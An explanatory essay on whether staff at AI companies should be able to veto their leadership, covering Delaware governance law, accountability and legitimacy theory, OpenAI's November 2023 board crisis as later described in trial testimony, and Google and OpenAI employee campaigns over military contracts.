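# Employee Veto Power over AI Companies: Legitimacy and Accountability

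## What is an employee veto, and who is supposed to decide?

An employee veto is the power of a company's staff to stop a decision that its board or executives want to make. It has drawn attention at the companies that build the largest artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back a few days later, after employees threatened to resign together. Writers disagree about whether to welcome this power. A venture capitalist, writing in Brookings' *Researchers United?* around January 2025, called the people who build AI "society's first line of defense and its last". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published by the Harvard Law Review in 2025, counts the same people among those who push AI companies away from their safety commitments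 and toward profit.

Judging between these views requires knowing who has the legal right to decide in such a company and how people without that right can get their way.

### The legal order

Delaware corporate law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Under Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a board of directors manages a company or directs those who manage it. Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them, with or without cause. The board decides how to choose the officers, including the chief executive, unless the bylaws set the method. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's summary of its law, directors owe fiduciary duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. Some major transactions need the consent of both the board and the stockholders. The board generally decides everything else, and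 judges will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest.

The statute's section on boards mentions employees only once, where it lets directors rely in good faith on information from officers and employees. Employees can therefore inform a decision, but the section gives them no part in making it. Those who own voting shares vote as owners, and the weight of their vote depends on how many shares they hold. Employees have a veto only if the company's charter gives them one. The statute allows a charter to give powers of the board to other people, so founders could, for example, give employees a say over the release of new models.

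A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can go to court to enforce those duties, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains. A nonprofit can also control a business, as OpenAI's did in 2023. Investors and employees held stakes in for-profit subsidiaries, while the nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure and could dismiss the chief executive. The board had no duty to make money for anyone or to follow the staff's wishes.

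Anthropic uses a third form, the public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with shareholders. The Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Employees presumably count among the people affected, but this gives them very little protection, because a director owes no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, and the affected groups have no right to sue.

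A recent Delaware ruling likewise gave directors more discretion in relation to shareholders but gave employees no say in how directors use it. When an ordinary company is sold, its directors must generally seek the highest value reasonably available for shareholders. Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) describes the Court of Chancery's holding that directors of public benefit corporations need not do so at the expense of the company's stated purpose and the people it affects.

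### Formal and de facto vetoes, refusal and command

A formal veto is a power, granted by law, charter or contract, to block a decision. Shareholders usually have one over a merger, because the board cannot complete the deal without their approval. A de facto veto can be just as effective, but it rests on what its holders can do, such as leave together, rather than on a legal right. OpenAI's staff had no vote on Sam Altman's dismissal, but it was reversed after most of them threatened to leave.

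Political scientists have a related term, "veto player", for anyone who must agree before the status quo can change. Belfield (2020) applied it to the American debate over military AI in *Activism by the AI Community*. He argued that government officials and company managers seem to have thought only they had to agree, and were unprepared when employees turned out to be a third player.

It also matters whether employees use the power to refuse or to command. They refuse when they decline to do a piece of work themselves, and they command when they threaten to leave to dictate a decision that belongs to someone else, such as who runs the company.

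The protest against Project Maven, a US Defense Department project that Google worked on, was close to a refusal. About 3,000 Google employees signed an open letter against it in April 2018, and in June the company announced that it would not renew the contract. The dispute was over work that Google's own employees would have to do, although asking the whole company to withdraw goes further than one engineer asking for a different assignment. The OpenAI revolt was a command, because it concerned who should be chief executive, which was for the board to decide and was not part of any employee's assigned work.

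Whether a refusal amounts to a veto depends on how easily the company can find other people to do the work. If it can, the refusal is an inconvenience and management still decides. If nobody else has the skills, enough refusals add up to a de facto veto. A veto can in turn amount to a command, depending on how many options it leaves the decision-makers. If employees block a sale to one customer, the board can still sell to others, but if they block the dismissal of the chief executive, the board must keep him, and the employees have decided who runs the company.

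### How a threat to leave works

The usual terms for this come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of an organisation in decline can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice), and loyalty makes them slower to leave and more likely to speak up. A de facto veto combines exit and voice. Staff speak up, and management listens because those staff might leave.

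Belfield takes his account of bargaining power from labour economics. Each side's power lies in its ability to impose costs on the other if they fail to agree, and to avoid or absorb its own. For a threat of resignation, a rough condition captures the idea. The threat works when

*p × n × c > V*

Here *p* is the likelihood that the staff carry out the threat, *n* is the number who would then leave, and *c* is the cost of replacing each one, including the work that stalls. *V* is what the decision is worth to the decision-makers. All four are the decision-makers' own estimates, so a bluff works as well as a real intention if they believe it.

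In a hypothetical example, a company's board wants to sign a contract worth $200 million to the company. Forty researchers object and say they will quit if it does. The board thinks there is a 25% chance that they mean it, and expects replacing each of them to cost $3 million. The expected loss is 0.25 × 40 × $3 million, or $30 million, so the board signs. The table changes one term at a time and keeps the earlier changes.

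| Situation | Likelihood | Number leaving | Cost per person | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty researchers threaten to quit | 25% | 40 | $3 million | $30 million |
| A rival offers them all jobs | 75% | 40 | $3 million | $90 million |
| Their skills prove hard to find | 75% | 40 | $6 million | $180 million |
| Two hundred people threaten to go, not forty | 75% | 200 | $6 million | $900 million |

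The expected loss exceeds the $200 million only in the last row. Headcount alone would not have been enough, because if two hundred people had no job offer and easily replaced skills, the expected loss would be 0.25 × 200 × $3 million, or $150 million, and the board would still sign.

A job offer from an outside employer mainly makes employees more likely to carry out a threat to quit. Quitting in protest normally means losing a salary and facing some months of uncertainty, and a board knows that most people will think twice. In November 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, assured all of OpenAI's employees that it had positions for them, which removed most of that deterrent. An offer to the whole staff also lets colleagues stay together, so it probably increases the number who leave.

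An employee's departure hurts a company more when their skills are scarce. The best-known figure comes from a Brookings commentary, which reports an accomplished technologist's remark that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. This is weak evidence, because it is one person's guess, reported second hand in about January 2025, and the commentary adds that the number had already grown by then. The estimates of the broader AI "talent pool" that Belfield collected, all from before 2020, ran from about 22,000 people to 300,000. The two kinds of figure measure different things, since a company can find thousands of competent machine-learning engineers and still have trouble replacing the few who know how to run a training job across tens of thousands of chips. Pay suggests that employers see it this way, as Brookings puts the packages of standout researchers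 at $5 million a year or more. The same reasoning implies that these researchers would have less leverage if AI systems learned to do their work.

Employees have more influence when they leave together, since a single resignation achieves so little. Executives control the budgets, which run to hundreds of millions of dollars or more for training one model, and the Brookings commentary concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release. Some people have resigned after finding that they could not change their company's direction, and others, often with similar ideas, take their places. A mass departure is harder to absorb because, as Belfield points out, these organisations cannot carry on with a skeleton crew. The fiftieth departure from a team of sixty does more harm than the first, because fewer people remain who could train the newcomers, so a large walkout does more damage than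 multiplying the effect of one resignation would suggest.

Staff also face obstacles in organising a veto. Few technology workers belong to a union, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements that limit what they can say in public, even after they leave.

On the other side of the condition, *V* is not always a sum of money. A board that expects more threats will consider the harm of having given in once. A nonprofit board has to consider how the departures would affect its mission, which may differ a good deal from their effect on the share price. The same walkout could therefore change one board's decision but not another's.

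### Accountability and legitimacy

The leverage condition explains when employees get their way, but not whether they should. Two terms from political science help keep the discussion clear.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences ranging from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens deliberately keeps the definition narrow enough to exclude transparency and consultation. Publishing information does not oblige anyone in particular to examine it, and people are consulted before a decision, whereas an actor accounts for it afterwards. A company that asks its staff for their opinion of a new model and then does as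 it likes has consulted them without accounting to anyone for its decision.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, define accountability in much the same way, as a right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them and to impose sanctions if they have not. Both sides must also recognise the standards and the judge's authority to apply them, a condition that bears directly on employee power. Pressure without that recognition is not accountability. In their view, the European states of the nineteenth century did not hold one another accountable when they restrained one another with threats of force.

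They also distinguish accountability from checks and balances, which require several parties to cooperate before anyone can act. The US president's veto is a check because it stops a bill in advance, while impeachment is a form of accountability because officials are judged for past conduct. If a company ever wrote a formal staff veto into its charter, that would be a check. A de facto veto looks more like the pressure rival states put on each other, because no one has agreed to it beforehand. Saying that OpenAI's staff held their board to account in 2023 would be using the term too loosely.

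Grant and Keohane describe two models of who may judge the powerful. The delegation model gives that right to the people who entrusted them with power, and the participation model gives it to the people their decisions affect. Shareholders who elect a board fit the delegation model fairly well. Employees do not, because they never gave the board its authority. They fit the participation model, but so does everyone else the company's products affect.

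Legitimacy concerns the right to decide. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Fritz Scharpf (1998) drew two kinds of argument for it from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government of, by and for the people. Input legitimacy comes from government *by* the people, in which a decision is binding because it expresses the preferences of those who must live under it. Output legitimacy comes from government *for* the people, in which a decision is binding because it serves their common interest and deals with problems they could not solve separately. In a company, input legitimacy would depend on who took part in a decision and by what procedure, and output legitimacy on how good the results are.

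Scharpf wrote about states, which can compel obedience in a way companies cannot, but two of his later points also apply to companies. In *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* (2003), he argued that neither effectiveness nor accountability can fully make up for a failure of the other, so good results alone do not give someone a right to rule, and a fair vote does not excuse a disastrous policy. He also observed that each additional veto player guards against the abuse of power but reduces the capacity to act, and this applies to a workforce that can block its board.

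Lincoln's remaining phrase, government *of* the people, may be the hardest to apply to a company. Scharpf holds that majority rule requires a defined constituency whose members share some sense of belonging together. A near-unanimous staff petition has excellent input legitimacy if an AI company's constituency is its workforce, but it comes from a very small and unusually well-paid minority if the constituency is everyone who will live with what the company builds.

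## How did OpenAI's staff overturn their board's decision in 2023?

In November 2023, the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had a board of six. Three of them worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. By the following Tuesday night, they had agreed to take both men back, and three of the four were leaving the board.

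Journalists reconstructed those five days largely from unnamed sources. Lawyers later questioned most of the main figures under oath, after Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company and Altman for betraying its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*. The case was about OpenAI's turn from charity to business, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman deserved to lose his job. The testimony should also be treated with some caution, because witnesses were recalling events from at least two years earlier and some had a lot at stake. Microsoft was a defendant, and Sutskever still owned a share of OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*.

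### From the dismissal to the settlement

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with the directors, which made it harder for them to do their job. The announcement gave no other reason and no examples. The directors named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected Brockman to stay on and report to her, but he resigned that night. Three senior researchers also left, according to a report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2023): Jakub Pachocki, the director of research; Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating risks from AI; and Szymon Sidor, who had been at OpenAI for seven years.

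Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives pressed the board to explain itself or resign. They told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in effect, that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* records Sutskever confirming this exchange under oath in October 2025. He also described a brief discussion, that Saturday or Sunday, of a merger in which its rival Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended. Sutskever opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more open to it.

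On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate his return. FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reports that the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. Microsoft, which had pledged as much as $13 billion to OpenAI, also promised a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

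The staff letter began circulating on Monday. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, but the three independent directors held out through the day. They gave in late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back, but not their board seats. OpenAI told its employees that the new board consisted of the technology executive Bret Taylor as chairman, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only old director to stay. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer. The board also promised an independent review of the events. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

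### What the staff demanded

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the letter in full. The signers wanted every director to resign, two new lead independent directors to be appointed, and Altman and Brockman to be reinstated. They suggested Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd as the new directors. Their demands therefore covered who oversaw the chief executive as well as who held the job. The signers did not object to any research project or product. They also did not ask for a board seat or a vote on future decisions, so they won a single decision and gained no formal veto.

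The signers' threat was ambiguous. They wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which left each of them free to stay. Two sentences later, they gave the board an ultimatum, writing that they "will take this step imminently" unless it met their terms. Newspapers mostly reported the ultimatum. The Guardian's headline for Milmo and Montgomery's report, *We will all quit unless Altman is reinstated, warn OpenAI staff*, left out the "may".

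Nearly all of the letter's complaints concern the directors' conduct. The signers said the directors lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, had negotiated in bad faith, had replaced Murati within two days, and had produced no written evidence despite many requests. The letter also includes Toner's remark about the mission, without naming her. But the signers did not deny the board's actual charge, that Altman had been less than candid.

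The signers' demands went well beyond this complaint. They asked for neither the release of the evidence nor a new, proper inquiry, though these were the obvious remedies if the problem was a lack of evidence and a hasty process. The directors could not have met the demands even by publishing every document they had.

Around 500 people had signed when the letter appeared on the morning of Monday 20 November, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to people with direct knowledge of the matter cited in The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Early reports put the size of the staff at anywhere from 700 to 770, so the first 500 signatures represented 65% to 71% of the company, depending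 on the estimate. The Associated Press (2023), which obtained a copy of the letter, could not confirm that every signature came from an employee.

### What the signers knew

Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, written that Monday, sets out the explanations staff had heard for Altman's dismissal, which were hard to reconcile. Sutskever had told a company meeting that the dismissal was necessary to make sure OpenAI's technology benefited humanity, and some employees took this to mean that Altman was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told them that the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances or safety, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear also denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement about safety. An employee who believed Lightcap and Shear could reasonably conclude that Altman had done nothing very serious.

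The directors had seen much more than the staff. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever had prepared a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. He testified that he thought Altman should be fired. He sent the memo by disappearing email, and only to the independent directors, because he feared that Altman would otherwise find a way to end the discussions. This secrecy kept the board's plan from Altman, but it also left the staff with no evidence to weigh once he was gone.

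The staff may well have been right that the board had given the executives nothing in writing, but at least two of the signers, both among the best known, knew much of what was in the memo. Sutskever had written it, and he testified that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, who also signed, as InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* reports.

Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her. She still wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she thought OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). These views are compatible, since dismissing a chief executive overnight can wreck a company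 even if he misleads his colleagues.

Sutskever changed sides for a similar reason. He had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. When they did, he feared that the company would collapse. The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’* reports that he testified at the trial that he "didn't want it to be destroyed". He did not take back what he had written about Altman, and in the same testimony he called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI.

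It is hard to know whether the memo would have changed many minds. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about it in his deposition, he conceded that he had not checked several of the claims. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. One claim was that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, and he never asked Lightcap about it. Another claim was that Altman had misrepresented a colleague's opinion about an internal safety review. Murati, the source of that claim, testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's safety board, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Altman rejects the portrayal of him as dishonest.

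The other directors' reasons also became public too late for the staff to consider them. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, as CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Shivon Zilis, an earlier board member, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. In a letter to Altman, the American legislators Warren and Trahan quoted board members who had accused him of withholding information and said they could no longer believe what he told them.

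Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* reported that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the letter was one of several grievances behind the dismissal, along with worries about selling new technology before anyone understood its consequences. Reuters could not obtain the letter. Toner's sworn account, the statements by Lightcap and Shear, and the later findings of an outside law firm all point to a dispute about trust, and little evidence supports the claim that the staff overruled a decision about a dangerous model.

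### Why the board gave way

On Sunday night the directors evidently still thought the benefit of dismissing Altman outweighed the harm any departures would do. They hired Shear even though the executives had told them to resign and investors wanted Altman back. By Tuesday night they had changed their minds, after Microsoft made its job offer, the staff sent their letter and Sutskever defected. Sutskever's vote alone cannot explain the result, because the other three directors still opposed him.

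Microsoft's influence is difficult to separate from the staff's. The signers cited Microsoft's offer in their letter, so there is no count of how many would have signed without it. The offer made it safer for them to leave and gave Microsoft an alternative to OpenAI. Nadella said on Monday that he would back Altman whether Altman returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft. Sworn accounts of Nadella's aims differ. He testified that he never demanded Altman's reinstatement, while McCauley recalled that he wanted to restore things to how they had been and that the directors disagreed. Nadella acknowledged helping Altman return, according to Daily Tribune's *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft* (2026). These accounts can all be true, since Nadella could have wanted Altman back and helped him without demanding his return.

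Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board. If the staff had stayed at OpenAI, Microsoft's offer would have brought it only Altman, Brockman and perhaps a few close colleagues, and Shear would still have had a company to run. Nadella's testimony suggests that the staff were the decisive resource. He said he was "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse".

The investors probably mattered less than the staff. Several of them, led by Thrive Capital, worked for Altman's return, and others explored legal action, but the directors owed their duties to a charitable mission, not to investors. OpenAI would need to raise more money, because ChatGPT was not close to making a profit, but losing investors' support would have hurt the company more slowly than a mass resignation. It would also have affected employees directly, because many of them expected to sell shares in a pending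 sale.

The directors' silence helped turn a dispute among a few executives into a revolt by almost everyone. Nadella complained that the phrase about candour "just didn't sort of suffice" when Microsoft had invested so much, and Murati also asked for a fuller explanation. Giving one on Friday might have kept some staff neutral, but it probably would not have won them over. Platformer judged that the board could never have beaten such a popular leader, even if it had communicated well. The best evidence for this is that Murati, who had supplied much of the case against Altman, still wanted him back.

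Microsoft's offer to hire the staff may explain why directors who were prepared to lose the company still settled. Toner had already told the executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission, and a director who believed this should have been hard to frighten with a walkout alone. But with Microsoft's offer, staff who left could have kept building advanced AI inside one of the world's largest companies, under Altman and with no nonprofit board above them. Even a director who cared only about safety could prefer a weakened board to that. This explanation is an inference from the directors' position.

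### Would the staff have left?

On Monday night the board was prepared to test the employees' willingness to quit, a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times. There were reasons to doubt that willingness. Signing a letter takes little commitment when hundreds of colleagues have already signed, and a person who holds back may stand out, so some signatures probably reflected pressure more than intention. Microsoft's new group was also days old at most, and had no offices, contracts or research programme that anyone had seen. For Altman, at least, the move to Microsoft was a fallback. In a message after his return, he thanked the company for being ready to welcome everyone "if we couldn't achieve our primary goal".

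Other evidence suggests that the staff's threat to leave was serious. Brockman and the three researchers left on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. Rival companies were also recruiting. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, asked OpenAI's researchers for their CVs and offered to match their pay. Altman later told the staff that OpenAI had not lost a single employee. But the three researchers who had resigned came back, and the board met the main demands before anyone's deadline arrived, so the lack of departures is not evidence that the staff were bluffing.

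The threat to leave could sway the directors even if they doubted that all 747 signers would go, because they could not safely assume it was empty. If only a third of the signers had left, OpenAI would have lost 249 people, and those with the most outside offers would probably have been among the first to go. If the board had held out for another week, many employees would probably have left, though it seems less likely that nearly all of them would have.

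### A rescue, or the defeat of a safeguard?

The case for the staff rests largely on the board's conduct, which the law firm WilmerHale examined most fully after the new board hired it in December 2023. Its lawyers reviewed 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of witnesses, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). They found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns, according to the summary OpenAI released in March 2024. The directors had expected their decision to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Board Reappoints Altman, Adds Three New Directors After Review*. Sutskever agreed under oath that the process was rushed, and attributed this to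 the board's inexperience.

On this reading, the employees saved a working company from a board that had not thought through what it was doing. It appointed two interim chief executives in three days and discussed handing OpenAI's leadership to a competitor, and the staff had no ordinary way to stop the board.

The review supports the staff less than OpenAI's headline conclusion suggests. The lawyers also found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" is modest, because a board may dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. OpenAI never published the full report, and the summary does not explain why the directors had lost trust in Altman, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI mess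 resolved* (2024) points out. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had also gained their seats through the settlement, and Taylor was one of the two people the signers had asked for. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt their independence, but he was too removed from the investigation to vouch for it.

Critics of the staff point out that OpenAI's founders put a nonprofit in charge so that someone could place the mission before profit, and that the independent directors held no shares in the company. Such a board depends on what the chief executive tells it. If he misleads the directors, they cannot judge whether a model is safe to release, even when no particular model is in dispute. On this view, the dismissal was relevant to safety even though the lawyers found that safety concerns did not cause it. The directors had concluded that they could no longer oversee Altman,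 and they used the strongest power they had. The staff then forced most of them out without having seen their reasons, and the company's largest commercial partner gained an observer on the new board.

The old board was hardly neutral, though. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. He thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at least once supported the idea. A few weeks later he voted with her to remove Altman. Both sides were therefore competing for control of the board before any employee signed anything, which may explain some of the directors' haste.

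The evidence justifies the staff's anger at the process better than it justifies their response. They had good reason to distrust a board that would not explain itself, but they could have demanded a pause, an outside inquiry and a hearing for Altman, all of which would have left the final decision with the directors. Instead they demanded that the board reinstate him and resign. The law firm WilmerHale later conducted the full inquiry that the old board had skipped, but by the time it began, Altman was back in charge and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

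## What else have AI employees forced, and where have they failed?

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, and no other AI workforce appears to have done the same. Employees have more often written open letters, petitioned a senior colleague or resigned one at a time, with much more mixed results. Google's staff have the longest record of such efforts.

### Project Maven and Google's weapons pledge

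Google left Project Maven after its staff protested in 2018. The Pentagon programme used AI to analyse drone footage as part of choosing targets. The protest letter gathered roughly 4,000 signatures, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, and several people resigned. That June Google also published AI principles, promising not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In October, as Belfield records, it stopped bidding for JEDI, a Defense Department cloud-computing contract.

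The protest is the best explanation for the decision on Maven. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Google's leaders at first refused to give up a lucrative relationship, then changed course as the revolt grew. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had said openly that researchers had this kind of power. Belfield quotes him as saying, "The best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet."

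Google's staff ran several other campaigns that year. In August, after news broke of Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, employees circulated another letter. Two of them warned their colleagues that protests by individual employees "cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions", because staff would have to fight each new project as it appeared. In November, 20,000 employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment. The walkout helped end Google's practice of forcing such disputes into private arbitration, but only for full-time workers. Letters against technology companies' work for US immigration agencies had less obvious results.

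The two employees' warning came true in February 2025, when Google removed the promise on weapons and surveillance from its principles after less than seven years. The promise the staff had won was a company policy, so management could rewrite it without asking them.

### OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Daily Sabah's *Google workers urge CEO to refuse AI use in Pentagon classified work*. By early 2026 it wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop these limits. When Anthropic refused, the government labelled it a "supply-chain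 risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Anthropic's management made the decision to refuse, so it was not an employee veto, but it prompted campaigns at two competitors.

Employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had ruled out (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). The signers believed the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in first. They argued that this could work only while neither company knew where the other stood. The letter had about 225 signers when The Decoder covered it in *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines*. By 4 March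 it had 957, according to Kim (2026) in the South Korean newspaper *Dong-A Ilbo*.

The common front did not last. Altman had told staff that OpenAI was working on its own Pentagon contract, with the same safety limits Anthropic wanted. On the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced a deal that allowed the military "all lawful use" of its technology. Employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman publicly apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. OpenAI then put a ban on domestic surveillance in writing.

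The employees therefore got part of what they wanted. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and that the rest might undermine the guarantee. It is hard to say how much of the change the staff caused, because customers were leaving at the same time and Altman had promised similar limits before the deal existed.

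### Google's classified deal

More than 100 Google employees working on AI wrote to Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, who had publicly criticised mass surveillance. They asked him to "do everything in your power to stop any deal" that crossed the same lines, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who organised the petition, says about 250 people eventually signed. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes the campaign in unusual detail, but it is one participant's account.

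Turner judged that sit-ins, strikes or the loss of 100 ordinary research engineers would have little effect on Google, because the work depends on a few people who are hard to replace. In terms of the leverage condition, he was relying on how badly losing each of those people would hurt Google, instead of on a large number of people. Dean was Google's thirtieth employee and helped lead the work on Gemini, its main family of AI models. In a shorter version of the essay, published under the name turntrout, Turner argues that Dean could have forced restrictions on the deal, or stopped it, by telling Google that he would leave over it.

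Turner understood that Google disapproved of staff organising through its large internal channels, so he looked for petitioners indirectly. He posted a message about the Pentagon's demands in a DeepMind discussion channel, then privately approached the more than 125 people who reacted with a heart. He also wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, which Hassabis passed to senior policy staff. Senior managers told Turner that Google would not sign the kind of deal he feared.

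*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean was one of more than 30 Google and OpenAI employees who publicly supported Anthropic by filing a legal brief. But Turner does not think Dean used his leverage against Google's own deal.

On 27 April 2026, more than 560 employees sent an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google would otherwise have no way of knowing about harmful uses and so could not prevent them. About two-fifths of the signers worked in the AI division and a similar share in the cloud division, according to The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026). A third of the signers kept their names private. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed, according to Financial Express' *'We call on you, Sundar'*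 (2026).

The next day, news broke that Google had signed. The contract let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". It included wording that the technology was "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this placed no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Bullock read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards if they stopped the government from doing something lawful. The letter kept gathering signatures, reaching about 1,000 within a week, according to a DeepMind researcher. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

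Some employees then resigned, including Turner and a Google director. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported the director's criticism of management. In October, Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned over the company's existing military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

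Dean also left Google, by early August, although Pichai tried to keep him. Turner welcomed his departure but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. In any case, Dean left months after Google had signed the deal, too late to influence the decision as a threat beforehand might have. Turner's theory that one irreplaceable person could stop the deal therefore remains untested.

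Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs had since weakened employees' position and that the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The DeepMind researcher said many staff did not know about the deal because Google never clearly told them about it. Workers' resistance to military contracts may have started to weaken earlier. Reis (2025) had already found some evidence of a decline in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*.

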